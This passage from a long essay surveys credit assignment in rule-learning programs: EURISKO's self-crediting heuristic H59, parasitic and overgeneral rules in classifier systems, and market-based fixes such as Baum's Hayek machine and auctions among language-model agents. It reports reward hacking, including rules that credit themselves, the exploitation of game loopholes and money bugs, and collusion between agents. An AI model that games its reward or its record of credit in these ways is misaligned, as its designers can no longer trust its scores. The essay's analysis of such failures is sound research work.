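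Johnson also writes that the heuristic "had learned how to cheat", though he softens this with "in effect". The phrase suggests that the rule tried various actions and found out which ones raised its score. Lenat describes only a program that produced a rule whose action raised the rule's own score, and there is no sign that the rule changed in response. Johnson doesn't mention the protected meta-level, so his readers get the amusing story but don't learn about the engineering problem, which was that an ordinary correction would have been open to the same manipulation.

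Just before this story, Lenat mentions another kind of mutant heuristic, which did little more than trigger itself repeatedly and so trapped the program in an infinite loop. This is a separate fault and easier to catch. Lenat explains that EURISKO kept average running times for its functions, so it could detect when it was in danger of looping forever. H59 produced no such warning and looked like a great success by the program's own measures.

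### The dispute over AM and EURISKO

The best-known criticism of this line of work concerned AM, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and rediscovered arithmetic, prime numbers and some well-known conjectures. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published descriptions did not match the program closely enough for others to assess the achievement or build on it. The background essay *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes some of the later criticism to misunderstanding caused by the informal pseudocode in Lenat's thesis.

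*Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, Lenat's reply with John Seely Brown, concerns the fit between a program's representation and its subject, and Lenat makes the same case in his 1983 paper. He explains that AM was altering short pieces of Lisp code and then working out what they meant, rather than really exploring mathematics. For example, the definition of a set of sets was a short test of whether something was a set and whether each of its members was one too. When AM replaced "set" with "list" in that test, it got a new concept that made sense. This happened often because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related, and Lenat admits that this makes AM's success look "much more like a fluke". As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the alterations stopped working well. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent,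 with AM defining, for example, numbers that are both odd and even.

This is a substantial concession about AM, and it suggests why H59 appeared so early. A program that makes small random changes to code will often find whatever its language can express briefly. Lenat had split heuristics into small slots to keep useful rules short, but an instruction to add a name to a list is also short. On his own theory, then, the redesign that made good heuristics easier to find probably made a self-crediting one easier to find too. Lenat doesn't draw this conclusion himself, and checking it would require the code.

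The complaint about AM applies more strongly to H59, because Lenat published no pseudocode for it and nobody outside his circle had EURISKO. Critics of AM could argue over the extensive pseudocode in his thesis, and Stanford users could obtain the program.

### What the recovered source code can settle

Lenat kept EURISKO's source code to himself, and when people asked in later decades he said he had no copy. The code surfaced in November 2023, a few months after his death. White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes a simple search for four filenames printed in Lenat's thesis. The search led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, where a password had blocked access to Lenat's files during his lifetime. Those files included AM, EURISKO and material for the war game. White_Flame found the code dense and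 often uncommented but thought it might be complete, and later added that another user had run EURISKO "with almost no changes" under Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system for which Lenat wrote it.

The instructions that come with Lenat's recovered program explain how to compile it, start it and choose how much it prints, but they include no results. *eurisko lives*, a post on a forum for Traveller players, says the people working on the code had promised to release the war-game files later. The post also calls EURISKO's fleets "optimal", which is more than Lenat claimed. The fleets won, but he never showed that they were the best possible.

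So anyone can now run a version of EURISKO and read how it handles Worth, but White_Flame doesn't mention H59, and nobody appears to have published a reproduction of it. Reading the source may not be enough, because EURISKO made H59 during a run and Lenat did not write it. Unless someone saved the state of the program at the time, the rule may be lost. Repeating the event exactly would require a version from before the protected meta-level, the same starting units and the same random choices.

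A looser test would be more informative. An experimenter could run the program many times with different random choices, leaving the list of discoverers open to every heuristic in half of the runs and closed in the rest, and count the heuristics whose Worth rises although the program's conjectures get no better. If these heuristics appear regularly in the open runs and rarely in the closed ones, the result would support Lenat's explanation of H59 and provide the first estimate of how common such rules are.

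## What have experiments with classifier systems found?

Lenat reported one self-crediting rule and published no figures on it. Classifier systems offer better evidence because they are small enough to run many times on the same task, and an experimenter can stop a run and read every rule. Parasitic rules appeared in at least one close study, but most of the damage that experimenters traced to a cause came from overgeneral rules.

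### Chains of rules and the first parasites

Holland's design depends on chains in which early rules prepare the way for later ones. In *Bucket Brigade Performance* (1987), Rick Riolo tested how well the bucket brigade works on long chains of classifiers. Strength passed back from the rewarded rules to the early ones, but a chain had to run many times before its first rules responded to a change in the rewards. A bridging rule that stayed active throughout, like Holland's "going home" rule, sharply reduced the number of runs needed.

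Classifier systems passed credit along an existing chain of rules more easily than they built and kept one. In *A Tale of Two Classifier Systems*, Robertson and Riolo (1988) varied the population size, measured what the genetic algorithm contributed, and tried chaining rules on harder tasks. They concluded that classifier systems worked well on tasks of moderate size but broke down on larger ones.

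Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg reviewed the field's problems in 1989. They called long chains fragile as well as slow, because the early rules tend to stay weaker however often the chain runs. One likely reason they gave is that random failures along the way make an early rule less likely to be followed by a payoff. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a rule ten steps from the payoff leads to it only 60 per cent of the time. The other is that later rules lie on more routes to the reward and so collect it more often. The equal strengths that Grefenstette (1988) derived in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* hold only for rules that always fire together.

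Wilson and Goldberg also noted that the genetic algorithm makes the rules in a chain compete for places in the population, even though they depend on one another. They suggested linking such rules into groups, called corporations, that reproduce as a unit. Liepins and colleagues (1989) instead changed the credit scheme. In *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, they got better results on simple mazes by combining the bucket brigade with chunking of classifiers and backward averaging, though they described their experiments as limited.

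Robert Smith (not the Smith who analyzed the bucket brigade as a market) made the most direct study of parasites. In *Memory Exploitation in Learning Classifier Systems* (1994), he set a task whose only goal was to use internal messages effectively as memory. The genetic algorithm found a fairly effective set of internal symbols, but parasitic rules emerged and limited how effective those symbols could become. Smith suspected that parasites may be unavoidable in a system that has to evolve its own symbols.

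Memory makes parasites possible because a rule that posts a symbol indiscriminately will sometimes receive a share of the reader's bid, as Holland's rule C1 could. Smith's preliminary trial of corporations suggested a remedy, because a group that contains a parasite earns less than the same group without it. Results from one task can't show that parasites are inevitable, but they do show that parasites can arise through ordinary breeding and reduce the system's performance, which the arithmetic alone could not establish.

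### Giving memory back to a system without messages

Wilson's ZCS has no message list, so it has no memory. In *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (1995), Cliff and Ross rebuilt the system, reproduced Wilson's results, and then added a small memory that he had proposed.

In these tasks, the rules steer a simulated animal across a grid of blank cells, trees and food. The animal senses the eight cells around it as a string of 16 bits and tries to move into one of them. If it walks into a tree, it stays where it is, but the attempt counts as a step. Each trial begins in a random blank cell and ends when the animal reaches food, which gives a reward of 1,000. Cliff and Ross used a population of 400 rules and runs of 10,000 trials, and they usually averaged the results of ten runs. Their score was the mean number of steps to food over the last 50 trials.

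The memory was a register of one or two bits. For each bit, every rule gained one symbol in its condition, which could require a particular setting, and one in its action, which set the bit to 0 or 1 or left it unchanged. The animal could also stand still while a rule changed the register.

In the first memory maze, two cells look identical, but the animal should go west from one and east from the other. With one bit of memory, the system learned nearly optimal routes. Animals that started on one side of the maze kept the bit at 0, those that started on the other side set it to 1, and the rules for the two identical cells used the bit to choose the direction. Without memory, the system learned to choose between the two moves with nearly equal probability. It still did far better than wandering at random, because a wrong guess added just two steps, one out and one back.

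A second maze had one view that occurred in four cells and another that occurred in two. Two bits were enough for efficient routes, but with only one, the system learned long detours. From one starting cell, the most likely route took ten steps and went through the same cell twice. Rules along this route set the bit so that it had the right value when the animal reached an ambiguous cell. These rules compensated for the missing bit, though an observer who saw only the route might have taken them for unnecessary intermediate steps.

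Larger registers looked unpromising because the number of possible actions triples with each added bit, from 81 with two bits to 59,049 with eight. An initial population of 400 could represent at most 0.68 per cent of those 59,049 actions.

### The corridor that should have been easy

The memory experiments had a more serious fault. After thousands of good trials, performance could suddenly drop almost to its level before learning, and then recover. Repeating a run with different random numbers changed when the failures occurred.

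Cliff and Ross first suspected that the memory was at fault. They also considered what they called deceptively lucky exploration. Suppose that one move is right in 99 per cent of the places that look a certain way, and a second move is right in the rest. If the system happens to try the second move several times where it is right, it will strengthen the wrong rule.

To exclude both explanations, they built a corridor of 18 blank cells winding through trees, with food at one end. Every cell looks different, so the system doesn't need memory. Only one move in each cell brings the animal closer to the food, so a lucky guess can't mislead the system. They expected this to be a trivial control experiment, but plain ZCS could not learn the route reliably. They then shortened the corridor and ran each length ten times.

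| Cells in corridor | Best possible average steps | Result with ZCS |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | Learned well, as in Wilson's original tests |
| 9 | 5 | Occasional brief failures |
| 10 | 5.5 | One failure almost as bad as before learning |
| 13 | 7 | Failures merged into long bad periods |
| 14 | 7.5 | Rarely close to the best possible score |

For corridors longer than 11 cells, the worst average performance was below that of a random walk. In one 13-cell run, performance stayed below the random-walk level for about 500 consecutive trials, even though the system had found nearly optimal rules earlier in the run.

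### Why good rules disappeared

Cliff and Ross traced the collapses, step by step, to two processes that make each other worse. In the first, rules for cells near the food crowd out the rest. Every trial passes through the cell next to the food, but only trials that start at the far end visit the farthest cell. In a 14-cell corridor, the nearest cell therefore gets 14 times as many visits as the farthest. ZCS also discounts the strength it passes back, here by a factor of 0.71 per step, so the rules at the near end receive about 85 times as much reward as those at the far end. The genetic algorithm copies the strong rules, and the copies replace weak ones that the animal still needs at the far end. Cliff and Ross counted the rules matching each cell and found a disproportionate number near the food.

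If the last rule for a distant cell disappears, ZCS creates a new one on the animal's next visit. It copies the current input, changes some symbols to #, and picks one of the eight moves at random. Seven of the eight are wrong, and if ZCS picks one of those, it has to repeat the move until the rule's strength drops below half the population average, which makes it create another rule.

This takes longer than it might because six of the eight moves from a typical corridor cell hit a tree, and a rule that hits a tree gets back part of the strength it lost, like the earlier rule that steered an animal into a wall. Each action takes a fifth of the rule's strength, but with Cliff and Ross's settings this return reduces the net loss to between 6 and 9 per cent. A new rule of average strength therefore survives for about ten steps instead of four. The system makes seven wrong choices on average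 before the right one, so it can waste about 70 steps in a single cell.

Still, this explains one very bad trial but not 500 of them. A trial ends only when the animal reaches the food, and by then every cell on its route must have had a rule for the right move.

Overgeneral rules explain the long failures. The second and seventh cells from the food differ in only two of their eight neighbors, so a rule with # in four positions matches both. The right move is south in the second cell but north in the seventh. A rule for moving south gains a lot of strength in the second cell, so it beats the weaker rules for moving north in the seventh. During the long failure in the 13-cell run, the system strongly favored wrong moves in the cells beyond the seventh. The rules responsible were too strong to have been created recently, and their conditions also matched cells near the food.

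Cliff and Ross checked this separately by training a population on a 4-cell corridor for 5,000 trials and then inspecting what it would do in all 18 cells of the full corridor. Of the 14 cells the population had never met, existing rules already favored a wrong move in eight and the right move in one, the farthest. Those rules had gained all their strength elsewhere, so the test shows directly that success in one place can determine behavior in another.

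The payoffs do little to correct the fault. The rules next to the food are rewarded once, at the end of each trial, however long it lasts, so they stay strong while the animal is stuck further out. The overgeneral rule loses strength in the distant cell but regains it when the animal reaches the food. This does not require a parasite, because the overgeneral rule gets credit for its own actions.

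Adding one or two bits of memory made performance in the corridors significantly worse. To test whether the grid caused the poor performance, Cliff and Ross also tried a continuous world with a round obstacle as a landmark and an invisible patch of reward. The average path was shorter than a random walk's 790 units but showed little lasting improvement, and individual runs again alternated between good and bad periods. Some rules sent the animal back and forth between two neighboring regions until it drifted into the reward. Each crossing counted as another action, so this movement lengthened the chains of actions that ZCS had difficulty maintaining.

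Their explanation is convincing, though they didn't fully separate the effects of overgeneral rules and crowding. A run without # symbols would have eliminated overgeneral rules and shown how much damage crowding does alone. They also used Wilson's settings throughout, so it's unclear whether the fault lay in ZCS or in those settings.

### Scoring rules by accuracy

Cliff and Ross noted that ZCS has no penalty for inconsistency, and they recommended Wilson's newer system, XCS, which has one. Penalizing inconsistency was an older idea than the bucket brigade. According to Bull's *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014), Holland and Reitman's first program gave each rule a predicted reward and cut the prediction sharply if the actual reward was lower. The program also used this prediction to choose which rules bred. It solved a maze with seven locations, but its genetic algorithm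 tended to fill the population with copies of one or a few rules. Holland then moved to the bucket brigade, which rates a rule by its average reward. With hindsight, Bull considers this perhaps the most significant change between the two designs.

Lashon Booker's 1989 system estimated how much each rule's reward varied. When too many of the matching rules were inconsistent, it made the consistent ones more likely to breed.

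XCS separates what a rule promises from how likely it is to breed. Each rule has a prediction of its payoff, an estimate of the error in that prediction, and a fitness that the genetic algorithm uses. After each action, XCS moves the error towards the latest gap between prediction and payoff, and then moves the prediction towards the payoff. It turns the error into an accuracy score:

accuracy = 1, if error < e0

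accuracy = a × (e0 / error)^n, otherwise

Here e0 is the error the designer is willing to ignore, while a and n set how severe the penalty is. With a = 0.1, e0 = 10 and n = 5, a rule with an error of 20 has an accuracy of about 0.003. If an overgeneral rule receives 1,000 half the time and nothing the other half, its prediction and its error both settle around 500. Its accuracy is then 0.1 × (10/500)^5, or about 3 in 10 billion, compared with 1 for an accurate rule.

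XCS divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of all the matching rules that proposed the same action, and moves the rule's fitness towards the result. An overgeneral rule with no such competitors therefore gets the full share, however bad its predictions are. Its inaccuracy lowers its fitness only when a more accurate rule for the same action appears.

In the earlier example, an overgeneral rule earned 1,000 in the first state and nothing in the second, where another action would have earned 300. If that rule is the only one for its action, XCS still predicts a payoff of 500 for the action in the second state and chooses it. The system needs a precise rule that predicts zero payoff for that action in the second state. Such a rule would die out under a payoff-based scheme because it never earns anything, but it reproduces in XCS because its prediction is perfectly accurate. XCS weights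 predictions by fitness, so the new rule lowers the predicted payoff of the wrong action almost to zero, and the system chooses the action that earns 300.

Bull describes two further changes that address the crowding in the corridor. XCS breeds rules only with others that have just proposed the same action in the same situation, and each such group waits a certain average time between breedings. XCS also deletes rules from the whole population, more often choosing those that belong to large groups, so crowded situations lose more rules. Frequent visits and high payoffs near the food therefore have less effect on how many copies a rule gets.

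### Is payoff really the problem?

Tim Kovacs compared the two kinds of fitness in *Strength or Accuracy?* (2000). He was especially interested in strong overgeneral rules, which have more strength than a correct rule they compete with. He showed that these rules depend on what he called a biased reward function, in which the right actions in different situations earn different rewards.

If two states are equally common and the right action earns 1,000 in both, an overgeneral rule that is right in one state and earns nothing in the other averages 500. The correct rule for the second state beats it with 1,000. The overgeneral rule wins only if the right action in its good state is worth more than twice as much as the right action in its bad one. Where every action gets an immediate reward, a designer can avoid this problem by giving the same reward for every correct answer.

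In a task with several steps, the designer doesn't have this choice. Kovacs showed that actions have unequal values in all but trivial tasks of this kind, because an action close to the goal is worth more than one far away. With the discount of 0.71 that Cliff and Ross used, an action three steps further from the food is worth less than half as much. Their corridor has many such pairs, including the second and seventh cells, which are both covered by one overgeneral rule. The right move is worth 710 in the second cell and about 128 in the seventh. Even if the rule earned nothing in the seventh cell and applied equally often in both, it would average 355, which is more than the right move is worth in the seventh cell.

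Kovacs concluded that accuracy has significant advantages, but a payoff-based system can do better than the early results suggested. In 2002, Bull and Jacob Hurst modeled ZCS with simple equations and found settings at which it should perform optimally. They then obtained optimal performance in well-known maze tasks. Bull adds, however, that ZCS seems particularly sensitive to some of its parameters.

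Reward sharing is probably part of why ZCS can succeed. Suppose a precise rule now joins the overgeneral one in the state where the reward is 1,000. They propose the same action, so each receives 500. The precise rule receives this every time it acts, but the overgeneral rule receives nothing in the other state, so it averages 250. The genetic algorithm therefore favors the precise rule. The overgeneral rule's average is now also less than the 300 that its correct competitor receives in the second state. Sharing thus helps to remove the overgeneral rule here, although it also lets parasites live off useful rules.

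In ZCS, parents give half their strength to their offspring, and Bull notes that this favors general rules, which act more often and so recover sooner. If breeding is too fast, precise rules may disappear before the system has had time to measure their value. Wilson had suggested breeding rules only within one situation to relieve the crowding near the food, but this can disrupt the sharing of rewards. Fixing one of the two faults in the corridor may therefore make the other worse.

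In experiments, basing fitness on accuracy has not always worked better than basing it on payoff. Christopher Stone and Bull found in 2005 that ZCS, which uses payoff, outperformed XCS, which uses accuracy, on some kinds of noisy task. A plausible reason is that XCS has trouble distinguishing errors caused by noise from errors caused by a rule matching too many situations. If the right action earns a reward of 1,000 or 0 at random, even the best possible rule has an error of 500 and an accuracy of 3 in 10 billion.

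XCS can also keep overgeneral rules in tasks without noise. Pier Luca Lanzi reported in 1999 that it performed poorly in some difficult mazes because such rules persisted. He suspected that the simulated animal hadn't explored enough of the maze, and performance improved greatly when he forced it to explore more widely. This fits the way XCS assigns fitness. A rule that is right in places the animal often visits and wrong in places it seldom reaches will have a small average error, and a more accurate rule for those rarely visited places gets few chances to develop.

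### Accurate rules that add nothing

A rule can predict its payoff well, and so have a high accuracy score, even if the system would do just as well without it. Suppose two accurate rules have the same action, one with the condition 1## and the other with the condition 101. Whenever the input is 101, both predict the payoff perfectly and each gets half the available fitness. The second rule contributes nothing and lowers the fitness of the first, much as a parasitic rule reduces what a useful rule receives when they share a reward.

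XCS has some defense against such duplicates. The more general rule matches four inputs and the other only one, so the general rule breeds more often. Later versions also use subsumption, which deletes a rule if an accurate, more general one covers every case the rule covers. But subsumption doesn't delete a narrow rule when two others each cover only some of its cases, even if together they cover them all.

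Memory can also produce rules that are accurate but useless. In a maze where no rule needs the memory bit, "go north and set the bit to 1" predicts its payoff exactly as well as "go north and leave the bit alone". XCS treats these as different actions, so the two rules don't compete for fitness and neither displaces the other. The number of such variants grows quickly as bits are added.

In a review of the field, Katarzyna Wasielewska and Franciszek Seredyński describe Lanzi's versions of XCS with a memory register. The first learned optimal routes in mazes that no system without memory could solve, but in some situations the memory was useless. A later version handled much harder cases. XCS can therefore use memory productively, but these experiments didn't test for the parasitic rules that Robert Smith observed, which survived on credit passed between rules that sent and read messages.

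Neither ZCS nor XCS has a message list, so rules cannot become parasites in ways that depend on one. This protection was a side effect, since Wilson removed the list to make the system easier to understand and improve its performance. The list's absence also makes it harder to tell how well basing fitness on accuracy would work against parasites. A fair test would compare payoff-based and accuracy-based fitness in otherwise identical systems with a message list, then delete rules one at a time to see which deletions reduce performance.

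In much recent work, the program learns from labeled examples and doesn't need to pass credit through a chain. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (Shiraishi, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts the shape of the region each rule covers and whether its boundary is sharp or gradual. If the shape fits the problem badly, a system tends to produce many rules that each cover a tiny region. More flexible shapes can avoid this, but earlier flexible designs often needed two to ten times as much training as simple boxes.

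Shiraishi and colleagues' system learns the shape of each rule's boundary by varying four numbers per input, and it favors sharp boundaries where these work just as well. They compared it with other ways of representing rules on 25 sets of real-world data and reported significantly better accuracy on new examples, with fewer rules. The system limits overgeneral rules by giving each rule a boundary that fits, and it removes redundant rules with a form of subsumption that works across all the shapes. Every training example comes with the correct answer, so no rule can earn credit for setting up another. The study therefore doesn't test whether parasites would return in a system whose rules pass credit to each other.

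## Can conserved money and property rights prevent parasitic rules?

XCS deals with overgeneral rules by rewarding accuracy instead of income. Another approach keeps income as the measure of success but restricts how a rule can earn it. Credit becomes money that no rule can create, and a rule can get money from another rule only by selling it something. In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed this as a solution to EURISKO's problems. In the 1990s, Eric Baum built a learning program on similar principles at the NEC Research Institute.

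### Why EURISKO invited parasites

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) call any set of evolving entities that interact under fixed rules an ecosystem. They compare ecosystems by asking which strategies would still do well after becoming common. In biology, an animal can take food by force, so the strategies that last are better weapons and defenses. In Miller and Drexler's idealized market, nobody can seize anything, so a trader can get goods only by offering the owner something the owner prefers. They therefore expect traders who make useful goods and check what they buy to displace the rest.

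EURISKO had no such protection, because a heuristic could raise its Worth without giving anything up. Miller and Drexler's main example is H59, which credited itself. They argue that banning self-credit would only move the problem, because heuristics could reward each other. Suppose a heuristic J rates other heuristics, and its ratings count for more when it has more resources. Any heuristic that J rates highly then gains by passing some of its resources back to J. Miller and Drexler call this a kickback. It gives J's ratings more weight, even though it doesn't raise the heuristic's rating.

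They also object that Lenat's protected meta-level keeps parasites out only if it contains every heuristic that assigns scores, in which case none of those heuristics can improve.

Their alternative is to protect only the code that keeps the heuristics' accounts, which needs no information about which heuristics are good. Heuristics would pay for processor time and for each other's services in a currency that none of them could create. Encapsulation, a programming technique that stops one piece of code from reaching into another's data, would prevent theft. Two heuristics that did nothing but reward each other would eventually run out of money. If they held 100 units between them and paid a total of 1 unit per step for processing, the money would last 100 steps, however they divided it.

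In a market-based EURISKO, a heuristic would charge its users enough to cover its processing costs, plus a royalty for the heuristics that had created it. A funder outside the system would supply new money and pay only for end results. Heuristics that judged others would invest their own money and lose it on bad judgments. Miller and Drexler did not run such a system, and they describe many of their points as hypotheses to test.

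### Why conservation alone falls short

Jürgen Schmidhuber built conservation into learning systems at about the same time. In his neural bucket brigade of 1989, network connections take the place of rules. An active connection gives up part of its weight to the connections that were active just before it, and only external reward adds weight to the network. His slightly earlier PSALMs applied the same principle to self-modifying programs. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes the PSALMs' language as Turing complete, meaning that it can express any computation.

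Conservation limits the total amount of credit but does not determine which rules receive it. Holland's auction already conserved strength in payments between rules, but the self-triggering rule still gained strength by taking an equal share of every external payoff. It did this without creating credit or breaking the auction's rules. To stop it, the system must also define which rules own the payoff.

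### How the Hayek machine works

Baum named his program after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version made up of small programs called agents, each with its own money, called its wealth. One agent at a time owns the whole task environment, called the world, and only the owner may change it.

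Ownership passes from agent to agent through a series of auctions. In each auction, every agent simulates the effect of its own actions on the current world and estimates what the result would be worth. It bids that estimate, or its entire wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, carries out its actions, and keeps any reward from the world. It then receives the winning bid of the next auction. An owner can keep ownership by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

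Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, own the world in turn and Z's actions earn a reward of 10.

| Agent | Pays for the world | Reward | Resale price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Y | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Z | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

X's payment leaves the system because there is no previous owner. The profits add up to 6, which is the reward minus X's payment, so the agents as a group can gain only what the world pays them.

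An idle middleman, which did well under Holland's scheme, loses money in Hayek's auction. Let H be the highest bid that any other agent would make for the current world. The middleman has to bid more than H to become the owner. Since it leaves the world unchanged, the other agents will bid at most H in the next auction, so it sells at a loss. In the example, an idle middleman between Y and Z would have to pay more than 9 and would get 9 back. This argument assumes that agents base their bids only on the state of the world and that the highest bid always wins.

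An agent that damages the world does worse because the next buyer offers less than H. There is also no shared payoff for a parasite to exploit. Baum had warned of that kind of exploitation in 1996.

When an agent's wealth exceeds ten times a fixed sum, it creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy that sum from its own wealth, and receives about a tenth of the copy's later profits. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the program deletes it and returns the remaining money to its creator. Every agent also pays a small tax on each instruction it runs. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum claims that newcomers can enter such a market only if they are more useful than their direct competitors. This claim depends on agents refusing unprofitable deals. Agents that start as random code don't do this, so the design relies on bankruptcy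 to remove those that overpay.

### Copying a stack of blocks

Baum and Durdanovic's main test was a version of Blocks World, a standard puzzle in which a program moves colored blocks between stacks. The agents have to copy a template stack, which they may not touch, color by color onto the stack beside it, using two other stacks as working space. They receive a single reward if one of them declares the task finished when the copy is correct. The attempt ends without reward if an agent declares it finished too early or the agents run out of moves.

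Training began with one-block goals and moved to larger ones as the agents improved. After a few hundred thousand attempts, they solved 100-block goals almost every time. In the best run, after about a week of training on a desktop computer of the time, they solved nearly 90 percent of 200-block goals with three colors.

The population settled into three kinds of agent. A few unstacked wrongly placed blocks from the copy. About a thousand others shuffled blocks and added some to the copy, each following a different sequence of moves. The rest declared the task finished. Nearly all the agents bid roughly in proportion to the number of correctly placed blocks, so whichever agent could make the most progress kept winning the auction. Solving a large problem took hundreds of agents acting in succession, with a reward only at the end. Classifier systems, by contrast, had rarely kept stable chains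 of more than a few rules.

The agents were helped by a function in their language that counted the correctly placed blocks. Without it, they learned to approximate the count and reached goals of about 50 blocks. When they were also given an instruction that made random choices, they learned to compute the exact count, but the computation was so slow that after a week they reliably solved only 20-block goals. An earlier version of the program also needed intermediate rewards. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that with these and some simple features, it learned to solve Blocks World problems of any size.

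Baum and Durdanovic also tried a neural network with access to the counting function, which reached eight blocks on an easier version of the task. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs, reached four or five. Because the same people built Hayek and tuned its competitors, these results may overstate Hayek's advantage, but the gap is very large. Hayek did less well on other puzzles. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, and over several runs it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in the sliding-car game Rush Hour.

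### Breaking the rules on purpose

A system with this many parts could have succeeded for reasons unrelated to money, so Baum and Durdanovic changed the economic rules and observed the results.

In one set of runs, Baum and Durdanovic changed only the auction, picking the winner at random with odds proportional to the bids, as in Wilson's ZCS. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube. The earlier example suggests why. If an idle agent bids 3 for a world that Z would buy for 9, it now wins a quarter of the time. It pays 3 and soon resells the unchanged world to Z for 9, a profit of 6. The previous owner's average price drops from 9 to 7.5, so the agents that did useful work earn less. Baum and Durdanovic describe the random draw as a violation of property rights because an owner can no longer refuse a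 low offer.

In other runs, new agents started with money that came from no existing account, and more than once a bug in the code also created money. Each time, the agents evolved to exploit the new money, and cooperation on the problem disappeared. Removing money was just as harmful. When the tax on instructions rose above about 0.00001 units, the population collapsed into essentially random agents.

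The auction test is the strongest evidence in the paper because it changed one thing and produced a specific failure. Baum and Durdanovic report the collapse in the runs with extra money but give no scores, so it's unclear how much extra money it takes to cause a collapse.

Strict accounting also rules out some correct programs. An agent that earns no reward directly survives only if, on average, it sells the world for more than it paid. A human programmer might well give high priority to an early step and low priority to a later one. In a market where bids work as priorities, the agent for the early step would go broke, even if the program was correct. Baum and Durdanovic blame this restriction for their first version's need for intermediate rewards.

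### A name in the record

H59 is a good test of the remedy. Suppose each good conjecture has one real discoverer, a user pays for it, and H59 adds its name to every list of discoverers. If the payment goes to whoever owned the conjecture when the user bought it, H59 receives nothing. It still pays for the processing it uses, so if it starts with 20 units of wealth and each entry costs 1 unit, it runs out of money after 20 entries.

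If the accounting program divides each payment equally among the names on the list, H59 takes half of every sale. Money is conserved, but the false entries benefit H59 as much as they did in EURISKO. A conserved currency therefore stops H59 only if the record that directs the payments is also protected.

Miller and Drexler's royalties depend on this kind of record. In their proposal, heuristics agree on their shares before they create anything, and encapsulation would prevent later changes. Some protected code therefore remains, as in Lenat's remedy, but it stores balances and shares instead of judgments about quality. Such code is easier to write correctly, and the heuristics that judge other heuristics can keep evolving.

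Baum and Durdanovic tried something close to a market-based EURISKO. They let some agents specialize in writing other agents, often by modifying existing code, and paid them a share of their creations' profits. The main program recorded which agents had created which. With creators, Hayek did 30 to 50 per cent better after a week than a control in which the program replaced each creation with a mutated agent. But the creators used so much computing time that the simpler version of Hayek did just as well. Baum and Durdanovic report no agent that profited from false authorship, and no agent had an instruction that could alter the record.

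### What a market leaves unsolved

Miller and Drexler expected fraud, monopoly, and booms and slumps to persist in a computational market. A simple rule can prevent theft, but to prevent fraud a program would have to understand every promise one heuristic makes to another. Miller and Drexler instead relied on buyers to notice when they had paid for something useless and to go elsewhere. A parasite can still live off careless buyers, and a population that constantly produces new agents may always include some.

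Collusion also survives in a narrower form. Agents can't enrich themselves by passing money around, but they can agree not to compete. Suppose two agents could each turn the current world into a reward of 10. If they compete, the price rises towards 10 and the previous owner gets most of the reward. If one stays out, the other can buy the world for 1 and share the profit. The reward is the same this time, but the agents that prepared the world earn so little that they may go broke, and then the reward stops. New agents should break up the arrangement by outbidding the colluding agents, if mutation produces a suitable one in time.

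The market prices side effects only if buyers can detect them. When a Hayek agent scatters blocks, the resale price falls and the agent bears the loss. Every attempt also had a limit on the number of moves, but the Blocks World language that Baum and Durdanovic describe has no function for reading how many remain. An agent that takes twenty moves when ten would be enough can therefore sell the resulting stacks for the same price, although the next owner has fewer moves left to finish. The tax on instructions discourages some of this waste. Miller and Drexler thought that processor time, memory and bandwidth could all have owners and prices, which would leave few unpriced side effects. Their argument doesn't cover effects that appear only after the final payment.

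Accounting rules cannot repair a flawed external payoff. EURISKO's warships with 101 crew members exploited a loophole in the rules of the war game, and a market that paid for victories would have paid for them too. An agent that found a way to trigger the payoff without reaching the fixed goal would become rich, and so would every agent that had helped prepare the opportunity, because the bids would carry the money back along the chain. Better credit assignment would therefore reward the wrong result more thoroughly.

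### Auctions with learned bids

Michael Chang and colleagues brought the idea into modern reinforcement learning in 2020. They used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. They proved that the best overall sequence of actions is then an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can increase its profit on a transaction by changing only its own bid (summarized in Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, 2026).

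Second-price auctions conflict with conservation of money. Suppose two agents value the current state at 10 and 6. The winner pays 6, but the seller should receive 10 for credit to pass back correctly, so the system has to supply the other 4. Agents could collude to exploit this subsidy. One could bid 100 for its partner's state and pay only 6, while the partner would receive 100, a joint gain of 94 for no work. Gemp and colleagues' agents couldn't do this, because their bids in this version are fixed at their own estimates of value. If the seller instead receives only 6, the system conserves money but underpays useful work. A seller whose costs were 7 would lose money on a state worth 10.

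Chang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by assuming that every agent has an exact clone. The top two bids are then equal, so the subsidy disappears and the seller gets the full value, but the winner's profit also falls to zero. Gemp and colleagues point out that nobody would pay to run an agent on those terms, or volunteer to have it copied.

They studied markets of large language models that differed in cost and ability, and preferred the older rule in which the winner pays its own bid. Each agent learned how far below its estimate to bid. In a small artificial task with only one possible buyer at some steps, the price collapsed and the agents upstream couldn't cover their costs. This is the reverse of parasitism, because an agent can do necessary work and still go broke when there are too few possible buyers. When several different agents competed, profits stayed positive, and the markets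 solved more tasks than centrally controlled systems did.

Interest in such designs had already begun to return. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) draws on economics and machine learning, citing both Lionel McKenzie's 1959 work on general equilibrium and the 2001 reimplementation of Hayek.

### Economy of Minds

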